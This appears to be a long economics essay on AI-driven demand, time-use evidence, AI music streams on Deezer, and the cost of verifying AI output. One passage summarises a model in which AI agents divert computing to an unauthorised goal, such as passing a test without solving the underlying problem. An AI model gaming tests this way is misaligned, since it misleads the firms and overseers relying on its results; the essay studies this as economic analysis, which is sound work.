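In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) tests the claim about labour on the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much work. Later, productivity grew faster than demand. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in woven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, and jobs in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains some of the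 losses, but Bessen attributes most to technology and changing demand.

By his rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.5 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.8 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

Bessen's explanation is that people buy a good for its most valuable uses first. Imagine a hundred possible uses for a length of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. At a price of $80, 20 uses are worth more than the cloth costs. Cutting the price by 10%, to $72, adds eight more, an increase of 40%. When the price is $10, 90 uses are already worthwhile, and a 10% cut adds just one. Bessen shows that elasticity falls in this way as the price falls for several common patterns of value, but he does not show that the markets AI enters will follow them.

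Levie's prediction fits the early part of this history if many companies have software projects that they can't yet afford. Once companies have built most of these projects, the elasticity of demand should fall. New products could start the process again, but Bessen's model leaves them out. The model also assumes that machines only partly replace people. If AI can do a whole job alone, more demand for the product creates no more work for people in that job.

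### Demand that takes up nobody's leisure

The best reply to the time argument is that much AI output is intermediate, so consumers never have to find time for it. Intermediate demand comes from firms or machines that use a thing to make something else, while final demand comes from the people who consume the result. Carmakers and builders, for example, buy most steel, and households buy hardly any directly.

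Computing has already grown in this way. Conversable Economist (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, who estimates that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. People never look at most of its calculations. But productivity has not risen 100 million-fold, and American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones argues that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so making all of it free would raise total output only by a limited amount. Demand for a cheap input can therefore keep growing long after it has delivered most of its benefits.

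Agents that search and buy for people could push demand for AI output well beyond what humans can read. podcastalpha's *Aaron Levie* summarises Levie's forecast that agents will use business software at 100 times human scale. An agent looking for a hotel might read a thousand listings and show its user three. The value of a better choice, rather than the user's time, limits how many it reads.

Suppose each hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the user, and the agent reads another listing only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The agent should read 9 listings if each costs $1, and 99 if each costs one cent. The 100-fold drop in price increases the number of listings read only elevenfold, an elasticity of about 0.5, so total spending on the search falls from $9 to 99 cents.

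The result reverses when a few candidates are far better than the rest. If examining four times as many candidates doubles the expected value of the best one, a 100-fold fall in the cost of each examination justifies examining 10,000 times as many, and total spending rises 100-fold. The search for new drugs or materials may be closer to this case. Research is therefore more likely than shopping to produce a Jevons effect, although promising drugs still have to go through trials.

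Rivals can also raise each other's demand. When two companies fight over a contract, each needs more legal argument because the other has more. In the standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Two equal rivals spend half the value of the prize in total, however cheap effort becomes. If legal argument becomes 100 times cheaper, they buy 100 times as much and each still has an even chance of winning. The elasticity of demand is therefore exactly 1, at least until the judge no longer has time to read all the arguments.

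Human time can also limit intermediate demand at an earlier stage. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) points out that someone has to turn a messy need into a task an AI system can attempt. He calls this expense a "packaging cost", which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. If a completed task is worth $50 and packaging it costs $20, firms will keep creating tasks as long as computing costs less than $30 per task. If packaging costs $60, they will create none, even if computing is free.

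Where people do the packaging, their hours limit how many tasks firms create. Garicano also considers AI that always needs some human input, such as judgement or legal responsibility. In that case, when computing is plentiful, human time becomes the bottleneck and all the income goes to labour. His example is radiology, where liability and the variation between real cases have kept a doctor involved in each one.

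### Where the demand ends

Firms' demand for an input still depends on someone wanting the final product. For example, the elasticity of demand for steel fell to 0.16 even though firms bought most of it. When people had most of the cars and buildings they wanted at current prices, cheaper steel could add little to demand.

But people can want a product without having time to attend to it. A studio that uses thousands of agents to make a film still depends on viewers' hours, since ticket sales have to cover the agents' cost. By contrast, when an agent designs a better drug or power station, patients and electricity users benefit without giving it any attention. Demand for these improvements can grow until people are healthy enough or have enough electricity, which may be a long way off.

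Investment can grow faster than consumption for years. Firms that build data centres or train new models create demand for chips and agents now because they expect customers later. Those expectations may be wrong, and if too few people buy the extra output, investment will eventually fall.

How much rivals spend on AI in a contest depends on the prize. Companies competing for customers can't sensibly spend more than those customers are worth, so consumers' hours may still limit the total indirectly. Armies don't compete for customers, so two countries that use AI agents to attack and defend computer networks could keep increasing their use for as long as their governments will pay. People still want the security, but they can never have enough of it while a rival keeps improving.

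Demand would become fully independent of human wants only if machines could spend money for their own purposes. A shopping agent doesn't do this, however much it reads, because it spends its user's money on the user's behalf. A company run by AI that put all its income into building more machines would come closer. Its human owners could still take the profits and spend them, but if they never did, the company's demand could keep growing without anyone consuming the result.

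## What people do with their hours as AI spreads

Most sellers of AI output still need human customers, who already have other uses for their time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers now have a few years of records to check for changes in how people spend their time at home, at work and as an audience.

### American time diaries since 2003

The fullest record of how people spend their hours is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). During 2025, interviewers telephoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over and asked each to recount the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., one activity at a time. On average, people had 5.2 hours of leisure a day and spent half of it, 2.6 hours, watching television. Cooking, cleaning and other household work took about 2 hours.

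The survey began in 2003. The table compares that year's averages, as Business Journal reported them, with those for 2025. Both sets of averages include weekends and people without jobs.

| Average hours a day | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Work and related activities | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Household activities | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 4.8 | 4.5 |

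Leisure grew by less than ten minutes a day over 22 years, even though smartphones, social networks and streaming made entertainment far cheaper and more plentiful. Time spent working fell by about as much as time spent sleeping rose. The population also got older, which by itself should have raised average leisure, since Americans aged 65 to 74 have 6.9 hours a day and those aged 35 to 44 have 3.9. Leisure may therefore have fallen within some age groups.

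How people spent their leisure changed more, though still slowly. Television already took up half of leisure time in the first results (Johnson 2005, *Work, Sleep and TV Top Daily Activities*). It took up 2.8 hours a day in 2017 (PLANSPONSOR, *Americans Spend About Five Hours a Day on Leisure Activities*) and has since fallen back to 2.6. Between 2015 and 2025, daily time on games, social media and other computer leisure rose from 25 to 37 minutes, while socializing fell from 41 minutes to 35. People aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half a day on games and computers, more than any other age group.

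Thirty-seven minutes looks low, given that the Facebook users in Goodman and colleagues' experiment spent about 70 minutes a day on that app alone. Some of the difference arises because the experiment covered only Facebook users, not a cross-section of the country. The survey also counts only the main activity at each moment, so someone who scrolls through a phone while watching television may be recorded only as watching television. The diaries also don't record whether a person or an AI made what people watched.

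The 2025 figures also include no diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shutdown stopped all interviews. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compensated by giving extra weight to diaries from the rest of the autumn. It notes that time use has varied little by season in the past, but it can't say how much the shutdown affected the results.

Given these limits, the diaries could easily miss a large change in what Americans watch or play, but they would be much less likely to miss a large increase in the total time spent watching or playing. So far there has been no such increase.

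### Time saved at home

AI might also give people more leisure by shortening their chores. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for this effect in browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to sort 160,000 websites into productive sites, such as search engines, shops, schools and job boards; leisure sites, such as Facebook and Twitch; and sites with both uses, such as YouTube.

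Comparing households that used ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT did not cause the extra time on job sites. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt the technology but has no other connection with the outcome.

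Blank and colleagues measured each household's exposure to ChatGPT by its browsing in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. A household has high exposure if it spent a large share of its browsing time on sites such as Wikipedia or Quizlet, where ChatGPT can help with at least four of the five main activities. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the least exposed third. Within a sample of 42,886 households, the researchers then compared those of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area to see whether the more exposed ones had changed their browsing more between 2022 and 2024.

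A household one standard deviation higher in exposure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. Its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more, and its productive browsing did not change. The method attributes the whole 4% to the few extra households that adopted ChatGPT, which implies that their leisure browsing rose about 4.5-fold and its share of their browsing time rose by 31 percentage points.

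The estimates are very imprecise. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing that runs from an 11% increase to an eighteenfold increase. For productive browsing, the central estimate is almost zero, but the interval includes a fall of nearly two thirds and a near tripling.

The source of the extra leisure is also unclear. If adopters spent as long as before on productive sites, they freed no time at the computer. Their total browsing rose about 3.5-fold, so the extra hours must have come from something the data don't cover, such as television, phones or sleep.

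Blank and colleagues argue that adopters would otherwise have spent more time on productive tasks. To estimate how much more, they examined how browsing changes when rain keeps people indoors and online. When rain raises a household's total browsing by 10%, its leisure browsing rises by about 14% and its productive browsing by about 9%. By that pattern, a 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing should have come with nearly three times as much productive browsing. Because productive browsing stayed flat, the researchers infer that households were getting more done per minute, and they estimate the efficiency gain at 76% to 176%.

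These percentages are smaller than the speed-up that the model implies. The paper calls them scaled gains, meaning the speed-up raised to a power below one, which reflects how little extra productive work people want as it gets easier. Under the assumptions that give 76%, the power is about 0.16, and households would have to be doing productive tasks about 32 times as fast as before. The speed-up is at least twentyfold under every combination of assumptions that the paper tabulates. Yet in the paper's own example of a task that ChatGPT shortens dramatically, finding out how to fix a leaking tap, the time falls from 20 or 30 minutes to just under two. An average speed-up larger than that is hard to believe, so the 4.5-fold estimate is probably too high.

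The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. In half-hours when people used ChatGPT, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with 55% for similar people who never used it. So people mostly turned to ChatGPT for tasks they might want to finish quickly. Adopters also shifted their browsing away from search engines and news and towards games.

The data do not cover phones, however, so a person who moved an hour of games from a phone to a laptop would seem to have gained an hour of leisure. The records also end in 2024, when only 16% of the households had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer and the site accounted for 0.4% of all browsing time.

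### Time saved at work

Workers who finish a task early may not get to keep the time. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American time diaries to compare occupations by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks. It excludes the technology industry to focus on workers who use AI rather than build it.

Between 2022 and 2023, working time rose more in occupations that were more exposed to AI. In occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure, the working week grew by 3.75 hours and weekly leisure shrank by 3.85 hours, relative to occupations at the 25th percentile. The effect appeared only in occupations where people had usually worked less than 45 hours a week.

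These are relative changes, so they could partly reflect shorter hours in the less exposed occupations. The effect is also surprisingly large for ChatGPT's first year. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33% of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupation used it and nobody did in the other, each user would have had to work over 11 more hours a week to produce the gap. Some people may have worked longer because competitors or colleagues had AI. But the study measures what ChatGPT could do in each job, not whether anyone used it, and exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, whose hours may have changed for other reasons.

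A second analysis covers 2004 to 2023 and measures exposure by comparing the text of important AI patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The same step up the ranking goes with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that when Jiang and colleagues compare each occupation only with itself over time. The lost leisure came mainly from relaxing, socializing and travelling, while screen time hardly changed. Their definition of leisure also includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent on sleeping, eating and personal care, so some of the loss may be sleep.

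Jiang and colleagues suggest three reasons why AI could lengthen the working day even as it speeds up work. First, when AI makes an hour of work more productive, people have more reason to work longer, and wages rose with exposure to the kinds of AI that assist workers. They compare this with Jevons's argument about coal. Second, AI makes it easier for employers to monitor effort. During the shift to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. Third, workers with little bargaining power can't turn the gains into time off. Hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms faced so much competition that customers got most of the benefit.

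In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) found the opposite among South Korean workers. They surveyed 5,512 people in May and June 2025 and asked those who used generative AI how it had changed the time they needed for each of their main tasks. People who had used it in the previous week reported working 3.8% less, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%.

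Time savings varied widely around the average. About half the users reported almost no change, while a small group cut their working time by more than 20%. Data analysis and problem-solving sped up most, by about 12%. Less experienced workers saved more time than experienced ones, and a few people said AI had made their work slower.

Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their output on a scale where 100 was its level before they used AI. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, often because they weren't yet used to the tools. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

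The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. If someone who is active for 85% of the working day does 3.8% less active work and stays just as long as before, their leisure on the job should rise by about 3 percentage points, more than twice the rise that Suh and Oh measured. Some of the saved time probably went elsewhere, perhaps to other tasks or to going home earlier. The correlation of zero means that people who saved more time did not report larger gains in output than people who saved less, but everyone could still have produced more. All these figures depend on people's own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

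### Why the studies of work disagree

The American and Korean results may both be right, because the studies measure different things. Suppose an accountant uses AI to finish a report an hour early, and a manager responds by assigning two more hours of work. The accountant could truthfully say that AI saved an hour on the report, but a time diary would show a working day one hour longer.

The studies also treat idle time at work differently. Suh and Oh asked people to leave out breaks and idle time when reporting their actual working hours. In an American diary, an office worker who spends half an hour reading the news between tasks will probably report being at work. A longer day at the office with more idle time would therefore count as more work in the American study and more leisure in Suh and Oh's.

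Timing and place may matter too. The American comparison of occupations ends in 2023, when few employers had settled on how to use AI, and the Korean survey took place two years later. Suh and Oh think many of their respondents had fixed workloads and so could finish early without having to produce more. Where employers can raise the workload, as Jiang and colleagues argue they often can, workers keep less of the time they save.

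Blank and colleagues found that households moved towards leisure. Although studies of paid work have conflicting results, this finding is easier to believe because no employer can claim people's time at home. Becker's model allows for more leisure or less, depending on whether the substitution effect or the income effect is stronger.

### How much AI music people listen to

None of these studies shows how much of their leisure time people spend on things made by AI. The best figures are for music. Since early 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used its own software to detect tracks made entirely by AI.

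In January 2025, Deezer was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. The later figures in the table come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer are now fully*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and Deezer's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
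|---|---|---|---|
| Later in 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Uploads grew ninefold in less than two years, but AI tracks still account for at most 3% of streams, and people do not listen to most of those. Streaming services pay royalties based on how often a track is played, so fraudsters upload many tracks and have bots play them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the same proportion holds now, real listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. For someone who streams two hours of music a day, that is 11 to 32 seconds a day.

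Upload counts are a poor measure of what musicians and companies expect people to want, because fraudsters also upload tracks that only bots will play. Cheap generation lets them spread the fake plays over thousands of tracks. When AI tracks first passed half of Deezer's daily uploads in July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that the company plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

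Deezer's policies also reduce streams of AI music. It labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners mostly have to find them themselves. Services without these rules may have larger audiences for AI music. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells its detection software to other companies.

The playlists of people who switch to Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without Deezer's rules. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who switched in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Yet 74% of streaming users in an eight-country survey for Deezer believed they had none. AI music has clearly reached many people who didn't look for it. But the figures don't show how often anyone played these tracks,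 and one track among several hundred may take up very little of a person's listening.

### Total listening time

Listening could in principle grow more easily than other kinds of consumption. Americans aged 13 and over spend about four hours a day with audio, not much less than all the leisure recorded in the time diaries. They can fit it in because they do much of their listening while driving, cooking or working, and background music needs little attention. People are awake for about 15 hours a day, so they have plenty of time to listen more.

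Media Confidential's *Edison* (2026), a blog report on a survey by Edison Research, puts daily audio listening at around four hours in every year since the survey began in 2014. The total covers radio, podcasts, streamed music and the sound of short videos. People aged 13 to 34 listen for four and a half hours, and those aged 55 and over for a little more than three and a quarter. Over those years, listeners moved between services and formats without listening for longer overall.

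The number of hours in the day can't fully explain why listening time is so stable. Many activities don't go well with music or talk, and people sometimes prefer silence. Demand for audio seems to level off well before time runs out, much as demand for artificial light did. New tracks compete mainly with other audio for the same four hours, and AI music so far accounts for very little of that time.

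### Why more supply might still make listening better

Four hours of music can become more valuable to a listener if the music is better or suits them more closely, but neither Edison's totals nor Deezer's stream counts would measure that. If AI produced a few songs that millions of people loved, average listening time might not change, and the tens of thousands of other uploads each day would do little harm to listeners who never came across them.

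People find it hard to recognise AI music by ear. In a 2025 survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test of two AI songs and one real one. This suggests that poor sound quality isn't the main reason AI tracks have so few listeners, though three songs is a short test, and failing it doesn't mean people thought the songs were equally good.

Many people also care who made the music. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement. The share of streaming users who would listen to AI music even once, out of curiosity, fell from 66% to 61% in a year. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes another survey, by the data company Luminate, in which interest also fell between May and November, although about a third of respondents were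 indifferent. These answers fit Imas's prediction that people will pay for things whose value depends on the person behind them, since a listener may enjoy a song less after learning that no one wrote it.

Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, especially as most people with AI tracks in their playlists probably don't know it. In Deezer's latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. Deezer plans to introduce a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results. How many people turn it on, and whether they then listen more or less, should better show how much AI music matters to them.

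## When checking limits what AI output is worth

Someone who dislikes an AI-made song can skip it in seconds, but a company that relies on an AI-written report may not discover a wrong figure for months. The company has to spend time checking the report or accept the risk. Checking takes up part of a fixed working day, which limits how much writing reports faster can add to a day's output.

### Speeding up part of a job

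Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that used to take 10% of the working day. The same work now takes 92% of the day. If the job requires all its tasks in fixed proportions, the spare time is enough to raise output by 8.7%. Even if the faster tasks took no time, output could rise by only 11%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The gain is larger if the worker can do more of the faster tasks in place of the slower ones. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, applies the CES formula to a worker who divides the day so as to get the most done:

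new output ÷ old output = ((1 − s) + s × b^(e − 1))^(1/(e − 1))

Here s is the share of time the tasks took before AI, b is the speed-up, and e is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest of the job. When e equals 1, the ratio is b^s. The table gives the rise in output from a fivefold speed-up.

| Elasticity of substitution | Tasks took 10% of time before AI | Tasks take 10% of time with AI |
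|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The two columns run in opposite directions because people change how they spend their time. At an elasticity of 2, they move towards the faster tasks, so tasks that took up only about 2% of the day before AI take up 10% with it. At an elasticity of zero, the same tasks took up 36% of the day before AI, so speeding them up frees a lot of time.

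Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, suspects that much of the work in logs of AI use wouldn't have been done without AI. He imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. If he would have spent five minutes a day on literature reviews anyway, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 and his estimated productivity gain is about 5%, even though he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. At an elasticity of 2, the gain is about 1%.

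Cunningham compares this to a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. If someone then spends 1% of their income on gold, everything they buy would have cost almost twice their income at the old gold price. But they are not twice as rich, because they would never have bought the gold at that price. He offers this account of AI use as a guess and suggests testing it by adding artificial delays to AI tools and seeing which tasks people drop.

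### The ceiling that review sets

When each draft needs a check, drafting and checking are close to perfect complements, because more drafts can't make up for a missing check on the first one. As Lijo (2026) states in *Counting the Bandages*, the speed-up on a task therefore can't exceed the time the task takes by hand divided by the time spent instructing the AI, waiting for the draft and checking it.

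The best figures for this ratio come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's tests of AI on professional work in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it. GPT-5 wrote a draft in about four and a half minutes, and OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts. Lijo calculates that the work gets done at most 3.6 times as fast if an expert reviews every draft.

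GPT-5 was well short of that ceiling. Graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, and if the expert had to redo the other 61% from scratch, the speed-up would be only 1.12. A model whose drafts were acceptable 95% of the time would raise it to about 3.0. Even a perfect model that wrote its drafts instantly couldn't get past 3.7 unless people also reviewed faster.

The 109 minutes only approximate the time ordinary review takes. Graders compared at least two pieces of work at a time, so checking a single draft might take less. But they didn't have to answer for mistakes they missed, and reviewers who do might take longer. Many comparisons of AI and human speed leave out review. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), for example, agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on audit documents that would take an auditor an estimated 2 to 12 hours, but the estimates exclude review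 by senior staff and any corrections.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They predict that as machines take over tasks, the human capacity to verify the results will become the main limit on growth.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, people divide a fixed amount of time among four uses: measurable work, non-measurable work, education and practice. Work is measurable if data can capture its results well enough to train and test a machine on it. Directing and checking AI is non-measurable work, but they count any check a machine can do, such as running a software test, as measurable. Human verification is therefore, by definition, the checking that machines can't yet do.

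Two costs decide what happens to each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of producing AI output but has no direct effect on the cost of checking it. Feedback time, or how long it takes to find out whether a result is right, ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a new company. Experienced people can judge the outcome sooner, but they earn more. If wages rise faster than experience, having the best experts check a task is the quickest option but also the most expensive.

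A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker. It has the work verified when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
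| Person cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. Corporate strategy is at the other extreme, because a plausible plan is easy to write and its quality may not become clear for years.

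The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Tasks that AI can do cheaply fall into the safe industrial zone if people can afford to verify them, and into the risk zone if they can't. Suppose people can afford to verify half of all tasks, and this share is the same for tasks that are easy to automate and tasks that are hard to automate. If AI is cheaper than people for 20% of tasks, then 10% of tasks are in the safe zone and 10% are in the risk zone. If computing power quadruples, AI becomes cheaper for 80% of tasks, and both zones grow fourfold, to 40% each.

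In this example, the measurability gap rises from -30 to +30 percentage points, although the risk zone already existed when the gap was negative. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the size of the risk zone is what matters for safety.

The model's main conclusion, that verification caps growth, is partly built into its equations. In those equations, only verifiable AI work adds to useful output. The rest consumes resources to the extent that it departs from what people wanted. If AI always did exactly what people wanted, this waste would disappear, but the unverified work would still add nothing. In practice, a correct tax return is worth the same to the taxpayer whether or not anyone checked it.

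The formula for the cost to verify is also questionable. It includes an expert's wage for the whole feedback time, so waiting a year for a result costs as much as a year of checking. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying the expert remains responsible for the outcome until the result is known. But one expert can wait for hundreds of results at once, and the cost of that responsibility depends on the size and likelihood of the losses, which can be small even when the wait is long.

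Catalini and colleagues do not estimate their model from data. In the core version, they take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, rather than calculating how each would respond to the others. The model shows how a shortage of verification could arise, but not how large it would be or how soon it would come.

### Why firms may use unchecked work

A firm could leave tasks in the runaway risk zone to people, but it has a reason not to if others will bear much of the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose checking a piece of AI-written software costs $80 and prevents expected losses of $200, of which the firm would bear only a quarter. The check would save the firm only $50, so the firm skips it, and its customers and others bear the remaining $150. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. If the law made the firm pay for half the losses,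 the check would save it $100 and be worth doing.

This is why Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability and compulsory insurance, both of which would lead firms to spend more on checking. They also argue that firms check too little because some of the benefits, such as better tools and knowledge of how AI fails, go to other firms for free.

The same conflict arises inside firms. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to AI, and how carefully to check the result. In its main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer has more at stake, gaining 14 or losing 12.

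If a worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and doing the task by hand takes 3 points of effort, the worker gets 1.5 points from doing it by hand and 3.1 from passing on the AI's draft. The worker therefore hands in the draft, which gives the employer 4.9 points instead of the 6.6 from handmade work. The employer loses out even though no one has misjudged how good the AI is. If the effort fell just below 1.4 points, the same worker would do every task by hand. Small differences between workers can therefore lead to very different habits, which makes it hard for a manager to tell how much checking goes on.

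People who trust AI too much can also look more productive than they are. Suppose errors take an average of five minutes to find and a worker believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. In Lijo's model, if the AI errs often enough that this worker still checks a little, the worker saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the extra errors later cause a net loss of 33 minutes across everyone, including the worker. A manager who measures only the time each task takes would reward the worker for checking too little.

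Sometimes the work of checking passes to the reader without anyone deciding to skip a check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, while each reader must reconstruct the reasoning to verify it. If an author saves two hours by leaving an AI-written argument unclear, and 50 readers each spend ten extra minutes on it, the readers lose more than eight hours in total.

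More checking is not always the remedy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models agents that divert some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised goal, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents also give some weight to the firm's profit. When they divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms. That risk weakens the market's discipline on the agents, because such a loss reduces profits but not the agents' test scores.

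If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Pinter finds that more verification alone doesn't necessarily make people better off, but that a small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can if all firms make it together. The model's only realistic-looking numbers came from asking language models for plausible values, so the size of these effects is unknown.

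### When checking is cheap or unnecessary

Checking work often takes much less time than producing it. The experts in OpenAI's tests needed about a quarter as long to check work as to produce it, and a computer can confirm in moments that a long list of numbers is in order. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. They contrast these with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

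Some checks need nearly as much work as the task itself. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of a statistical analysis, where judging whether the analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing it. A researcher who uses an agent therefore replaces most of the work of producing results with the work of checking them.

Whether an error is worth catching depends on how long it would take to fix later. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which consultants tackled a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the AI saved 1,150 minutes but produced 24.5 more wrong answers, so it was worth using only if each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

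The AI's reliability matters too. Lijo's model includes it, although Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost to verify does not. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but leads to a loss of 600 minutes if it's missed. A sensible reviewer keeps checking until the chance that an undetected error remains is about 0.85%, since after that another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. This takes about 12 minutes a draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, but less than a minute if 1% do.

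In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still go out with an error. On these assumptions, better AI first makes the work faster without making it more accurate. Accuracy improves only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and by then nobody needs to check them.

Someone has to establish that the AI has become this reliable. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row without an error would be enough for 95% confidence. If each took an hour to check and the firm went on to use 100,000 similar drafts, the checking would average about 13 seconds a draft. Verification would then be closer to a one-off job for each kind of task than a step repeated for every piece of output, which greatly weakens the claim that it must hold back growth.

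The calculation is far less favourable when mistakes are disastrous. If a missed error cost 100 times as much, the firm would need about 36,000 clean drafts. It would also have to start again after switching models or types of task. Unverified AI is therefore most worrying where failures are rare and expensive, and least worrying for routine work repeated many times.

Buyers can avoid checking if the seller has enough to lose. Restaurant customers rarely inspect the kitchen, because a restaurant that makes people ill will lose business. Reputation works less well for pension advice, where the customer may not discover a mistake for 30 years. A guarantee can help by making the seller pay for mistakes. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks would be the ones to profit.

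An insurer still needs to know how often the AI fails, so somebody has to check a sample. Insurance also works best when customers suffer losses at different times. If thousands of firms rely on the same model, a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Better tools can also make checking faster. *U-Lens* (2026) tested an interface that helps people decide what to check in long AI-written answers. The interface reduced the average time for the whole task from 28.8 minutes to 22.3. People using it spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 for people with a simpler display of the AI's confidence. *HANSEL* (2026) tested interactive evidence for answers that agents find on the web. Among people who reached the right verdict, half of those with the tool never had to look elsewhere, compared with 5% of those without it.

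*The Checking Problem* (2026) examines AI in regulated firms. When a tool did not indicate its confidence, reviewers could not safely skip any of its output. Making the tool cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to review to 49%, but errors exceeded the agreed limit in 3 of 20 configurations.

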